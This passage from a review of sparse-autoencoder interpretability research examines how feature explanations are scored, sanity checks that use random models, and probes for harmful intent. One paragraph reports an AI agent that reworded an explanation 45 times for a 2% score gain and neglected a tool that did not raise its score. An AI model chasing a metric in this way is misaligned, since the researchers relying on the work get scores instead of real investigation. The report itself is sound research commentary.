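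Chen found stored runs for only 12 of the first 1,200 features in one layer 20 Gemma Scope SAE. Those runs use windows of 127 tokens, and the peak can be anywhere in the window. The equivalent of the token-nine rule, which looks at the centre of the window, scores 0.552, little better than guessing. Counting marks still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models. Chen also found that in the current version of Delphi, the explainer has already seen ten of each feature's 50 test passages.

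A fuzzing score of 0.84 is therefore hard to interpret alone. How far the score falls when the scorer is given another feature's explanation is more informative. Chen made this comparison for 49 of the GPT-2 features, using 64-token windows cut from web text at random positions so that the position of the peak gave no cue. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers, and it predicted the activation on each token, as in the simulation test. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with another feature's. With an open model of 8 billion parameters as the scorer, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations clearly contain information about when the features are active, though a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in activation.

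Jev had scored higher (0.478) on Neuronpedia's centred windows. Those windows are also shorter and include a different mix of passages, so the centring may not explain the whole difference. The features ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73), and a test Chen had specified in advance did not show that the cue changes the ranking.

### Careful explanations with low scores

If automatic scores measure quality, better explanations should score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They wanted each explanation to be short, have clear boundaries, cover most of the feature's activations, including weak ones, hold up against attempts to disprove it, and mention any clear effect the feature has on the model's output.

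Nineteen of the 50 explanations failed these criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature is better understood through the output it promotes. Two were factually wrong, including one that described a feature for tokens ending in "u" as one for short substrings. The remaining three were unclear or too long. This 38% failure rate is not quite an error rate, because an explanation can predict every activation even if it is hard to read or omits an effect on the output.

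Interpretability researchers then wrote their own explanations for features of this SAE. They could try out text on Neuronpedia and amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed. On the 27 features with scores for both methods, the human explanations averaged 58.0% on detection and 58.9% on fuzzing, while Delphi's averaged 85.1% and 78.8%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne blame the scoring. They think the human explanations are better, because they cover the noisy weaker activations and state the exceptions, but that a language model has difficulty applying such detailed explanations. One feature supports this reading well. Delphi's explanation, the phrase "so far", scored 97.5%, while the human explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the human one, and few random passages contain the extra phrases,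 so a competent scorer should have given the two explanations similar scores even if the additions were wrong.

The other reading is that many of the human explanations were poor. The main evidence for their quality is that the researchers wrote them to satisfy certain criteria. One explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5%, well below chance, although Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate in manual tests. Human explanations don't always score badly, since the EleutherAI team found that theirs scored about as well as those written by language models. Each reading could be true of some features. Researchers could settle the question by writing new texts from each explanation and running the model on them, as Huang and colleagues did for neurons.

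Optimizing for these scores is also risky. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that could test hypotheses about a feature and revise its explanation. For one feature, it tried rephrasing the explanation 45 times to gain a 2% improvement, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for studying a feature's effect on the model's output, because the findings did not raise the score.

Automatic measures can also give bad features high scores. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts use a visual tool to sort 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B from Neuronpedia. One category was noisy features, which are active on passages with no common pattern. A rule that applied default thresholds to automatic measures caught only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. In the experts' sessions, a classifier extended their labels to the remaining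 features. These sessions caught between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, but recognized fewer of the well-explained features than the rule did.

These percentages come from 233 features, and one author, who consulted a language model, assigned the reference labels. The tool had also steered the experts towards ambiguous cases, so the rule would probably do better on typical features.

### Testing features without explanations

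A low detection score can result from a problem with the feature, the explanation or the scorer. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the explanation as a possible cause by not using one. They call a feature interpretable if a person who has seen some activating examples can tell which other passages activate it, even if nobody can put the pattern into words.

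In their main test, intruder detection, the evaluator sees five passages with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature at similar strengths, and the fifth activates only other features. The evaluator has to pick out the fifth, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

On 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, people were right 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely agreed with them about which features were easy (correlation 0.83). The human evaluators were Paulo and Belrose themselves, which is a weakness, but their scores agreed closely with each other on a smaller set of 40 features (correlation 0.87).

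In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it at a different strength. If the feature only marked whether one concept was present, the odd one out should be impossible to find. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. This is further evidence that top examples differ recognizably from weak ones.

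The second test, example embedding, takes less compute. A small model turns each passage into a vector, and the score is high if activating passages are closer to each other than to inactive ones. The score's correlation with human accuracy at finding intruders was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing and only 0.48 for detection. The advantage of the new tests over fuzzing is therefore that nobody has to choose an explainer or a prompt for it, not that they agree more closely with people.

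Fuzzing did surprisingly well, given that van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable even when only the wording of the explanation changed. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose tested each feature on 100 prompts, which averages out some of the noise.

Intruder detection can show that a feature's activating passages have something in common, but not that a particular label describes what they share or that the feature is active on every text that fits the label. On 50 Gemma Scope features, Paulo and Belrose compared only automatic tests with each other and had no people do intruder detection. Intruder detection by a language model had a correlation of 0.83 with fuzzing and 0.67 with detection.

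## Does an interpretable feature show what the model computes?

An explanation can correctly describe every passage that activates a feature and still be uninformative about what the model computes. Words recur in text, and words on the same subject occur together, so any method that sorts activations into groups will probably find some that match concepts, whether or not the model uses them. To test for this, some researchers replace part of the system with random numbers and check whether interpretability scores fall, while others change a feature's value and observe the model's output.

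### SAEs on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models that had learned little or nothing. They used the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

- every weight replaced by random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
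- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the model;
- the model as it stood before training began.

The control used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so no feature could consistently track a word.

The team then had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the random versions overlapped with those of the trained model, while the control scored near chance. But random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between the random and trained versions of their single-layer model.

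A random network can have interpretable features because random weights need not destroy the structure of the input. Suppose that a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the few properties present and each column of D is the direction of one property. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few properties are still present but in new directions, and an SAE may be able to recover them. In small simulations, random two-layer networks even seemed to make their inputs easier to describe with few features. Heap and colleagues do not establish how much each effect contributes in a full language model.

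Heap and colleagues think the scores miss how abstract a feature is. As a rough measure of abstraction, they calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, where features mostly responded to one token or a handful. A label like "the word dog" is correct for such a feature and easy to write and score, so a high average score could come from features that only respond to particular tokens. The result doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does.

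### Random features on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the SAE random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and never change, so the SAE learns only when to activate each feature.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 would mean no change.
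- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each feature are random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

According to the paper's summary, these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability score is the accuracy of a detection test. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant feature classifies texts, for example by sentiment. In causal editing, the experimenters replace some feature values on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". An ideal edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still completing "People in Paris speak" with "French".

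The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no baseline does well on everything. These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12, with about 160 features active on each token:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
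| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two designs and three choices of model and layer, even with only three training runs each. "Match" is therefore too strong a word, although the gaps are often small for SAEs that are partly random.

One reply is that the baselines are not random enough. They still learn something, and they all use the activations of a trained model, so they inherit any structure the model has put there. This reply is convincing for interpretability, because the score depends only on when a feature is active, as Chanin's shuffled decoder also showed. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when its features should activate. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

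The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also still change substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a new direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any given concept's direction. But a feature could still learn a similarity of 0.6 to that concept, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves a component of only 0.31, but this reduced the probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so these two scores are not very sensitive to what the directions have learned.

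The reply is thus a stronger defense of SAEs than of the scores. Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment on the method.

In their other experiment, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including the JumpReLU design used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK design recovered 43%. Real concepts are correlated in ways that these directions were not, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from features that mostly don't match the true directions.

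### What a feature does to the output

Finding out whether a model uses a particular feature requires intervening on it. Explanations based on activating examples had already done poorly in Huang and colleagues' interventions on neurons, possibly because they describe only what activates a unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. When the feature is amplified, the model writes about war. Together, the activating text and the output suggest that the feature promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars, which the activating examples alone would not reveal.

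They proposed two ways to describe a feature's effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and gives an explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

To test an explanation, the team amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and did the same with two other features chosen at random. They then gave a language model the explanation and the three sets of text, and asked it to pick the set that came from the explained feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For Gemma Scope features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to), the language model picked correctly 49.2% of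 the time with conventional explanations, and 56.5% and 54.9% with the two output-based kinds. Combining all the information raised its accuracy to about 66%.

Conventional explanations did better on a test of what activates the feature, but only about 57% of them passed. That is low for such a lenient test. An explanation passes if five sentences written to fit it activate the feature more on average than five neutral ones. Adding output information improved results on this test too, so what activates a feature is not independent of how the feature affects the output.

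Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features. The explanations were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they complemented each other, as in the war example, and in another 23 the output explanation was a more general version of the input explanation. The remaining 13 had no clear relation. All of these explanations had passed both tests, so agreement among features in general is probably lower. Detection and fuzzing don't measure whether an explanation correctly describes a feature's effect on the output.

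Many features may not promote any set of tokens that a person could name. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights alone to look for features that do. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "cold", with fewer in the middle layers than at either end. This proportion depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. The features they identified do affect the output. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, setting one to zero changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent group did. Other features could matter in ways that a list of tokens doesn't show, for example by changing which earlier words the next layer draws on.

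### Supposed reasoning features

Whether a feature tracks text or takes part in a computation matters most when its label names something the model does. Several teams have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions with those on ordinary text. But worked solutions contain more words like "wait", "let" and "therefore", so a feature that detects those words would also activate more on them.

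Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested such features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, many with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. For each combination they did the following:

1. Select the 100 features whose activations differ most between reasoning text and general web text.
2. Find the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, and insert a few of them into passages of ordinary text.
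3. For features that don't respond, have the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what the feature detects and write counterexamples. Some are texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and others are paraphrases of reasoning text that should not.

Between 45% and 90% of the selected features responded to the inserted tokens. A feature counted as responding if its largest effect across several ways of inserting the tokens was at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. With a cutoff of 0.8 standard deviations, the range in the main experiments was 23% to 66%.

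The team analysed 248 of the features that did not respond and found counterexamples for all of them. A text without reasoning, such as an informal complaint about a noisy coffee machine, counted if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase of reasoning, such as a proof phrased in an unusual way, counted if it brought the activation below 5%. Many features responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

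This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these features, but the standard is demanding. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final classification. Running the same search on features with simple concepts, like the dashboard feature, would show how many of them pass. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which a test of single features would not detect.

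They offer a reason why SAEs might favour the cue over the reasoning. Suppose each reasoning text adds a fixed cue of size 1 in one direction, plus a varying part of the same total size spread over 100 other directions, so that each of those has a typical value of only 0.1. With a sparsity penalty of λ|z| on each feature, the best choice is to shrink every value by λ/2 and set anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ/2 is 0.3, the cue keeps a value of 0.7, but less than 1% of the varying part's squared length survives. This assumes an idealized SAE with one feature for each direction, so it explains how the problem could arise but doesn't establish that it arose this way.

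The team also amplified the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B. None improved the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One reduced the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. That feature clearly affects the output, but forcing any feature to an unusually high value can disrupt a model, so the drop doesn't show whether the feature is involved in reasoning.

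### Does selection by activation find the features that matter?

Even when nobody disputes the labels, the features most closely associated with a behaviour may not be the ones that affect it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Running the model on ordinary text would not reveal this, because the two activations would be equal every time.

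A researcher with access to the model can do better by calculating gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. If an intervention changes the activations H by Δ(H), and F is the output, its approximate average effect is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

This takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt. Guo and colleagues compared α with predictions from a linear regression of the output on each feature's activation, using GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven simple tasks. They then set single features to zero. In the cases where the output changed, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

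The scoring partly explains why the result is below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The regression reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, and the team counted a prediction of no change as wrong. But versions that averaged over all tokens still overstated the effects.

The choice of method also changes which features a researcher would pick. In 28 combinations of model and task, the team checked whether each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest effect when amplified. It was in 16 cases for the gradient, one for the regression, and three for a more elaborate activation-based method. Sets of features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or regression, in every model and task. Their effects were larger than those of sets chosen by the more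 elaborate method on three of the four models, but smaller on Gemma 2 2B.

In an example the team chose afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the elaborate method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Gradient estimates predicted both results, but they become unreliable for large changes, such as amplifying a feature to five times its highest observed value. They also measure only how much a feature matters for a given output, so a feature with a large α can still have the wrong label.

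### A change of priorities at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the team behind Gemma Scope, published their own assessment of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, SAEs should already help with some practical task. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with types of jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The researchers expected a probe built from a few SAE features to generalize better because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

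On Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary probe instead scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new kinds of prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A set of around 20 features fitted that data but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model represents, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts. One commenter called the test unfair because it uses a human definition of harm, and the model's may differ slightly. Predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a better test of whether features show what the model computes. This objection makes the result weaker evidence about the model's concepts, but the result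 is still evidence of how well SAEs detect harmful intent as humans define it.

The update also criticizes the practice of averaging interpretability scores over features sampled uniformly. Suppose that an SAE has 9,900 features that score 0.9 and are each active on 0.01% of tokens, and 100 that score 0.2 and are each active on 20%. The ordinary average is 0.89. But on a typical token, about 20 of the 21 active features are the poorly understood ones. Weighting each score s by the feature's frequency p gives

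Σps / Σp ≈ 0.23

This is an extreme case, but Smith and colleagues found that more frequent features tended to be less interpretable at every sparsity level they tried, and Zhang and Wang later found much the same for dominant features. The team recommends reporting both averages.

The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of the probing result and similar disappointments elsewhere. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but said they were not useless and that it might return to them. SAE features did prove useful in the same update by revealing that only the harmless prompts in the training data contained questions, a flaw that any probe could have exploited. Correcting such flaws also improved the ordinary probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs.

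That judgement was about the SAEs of early 2025, and two of the people who made it soon contributed to a more favourable result. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues used SAE features to explore large collections of text. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features were active, so one pass checked the document for tens of thousands of possible properties. When they compared the writing of different AI models, this method found larger differences than a language model did when asked to find them, and it used between an eighth and a half as many tokens.

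These uses require much less of a feature than the claim that a model computes with it. The documents can come from any source, so the features only have to track properties of text. The team also rewrote many of the labels and checked the findings separately. In the training data of the model Tulu 3, for example, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". To find out whether Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, Jiang and colleagues gave it new prompts. It used the phrase mainly on problems that had several parts and involved a character, including some about programming.
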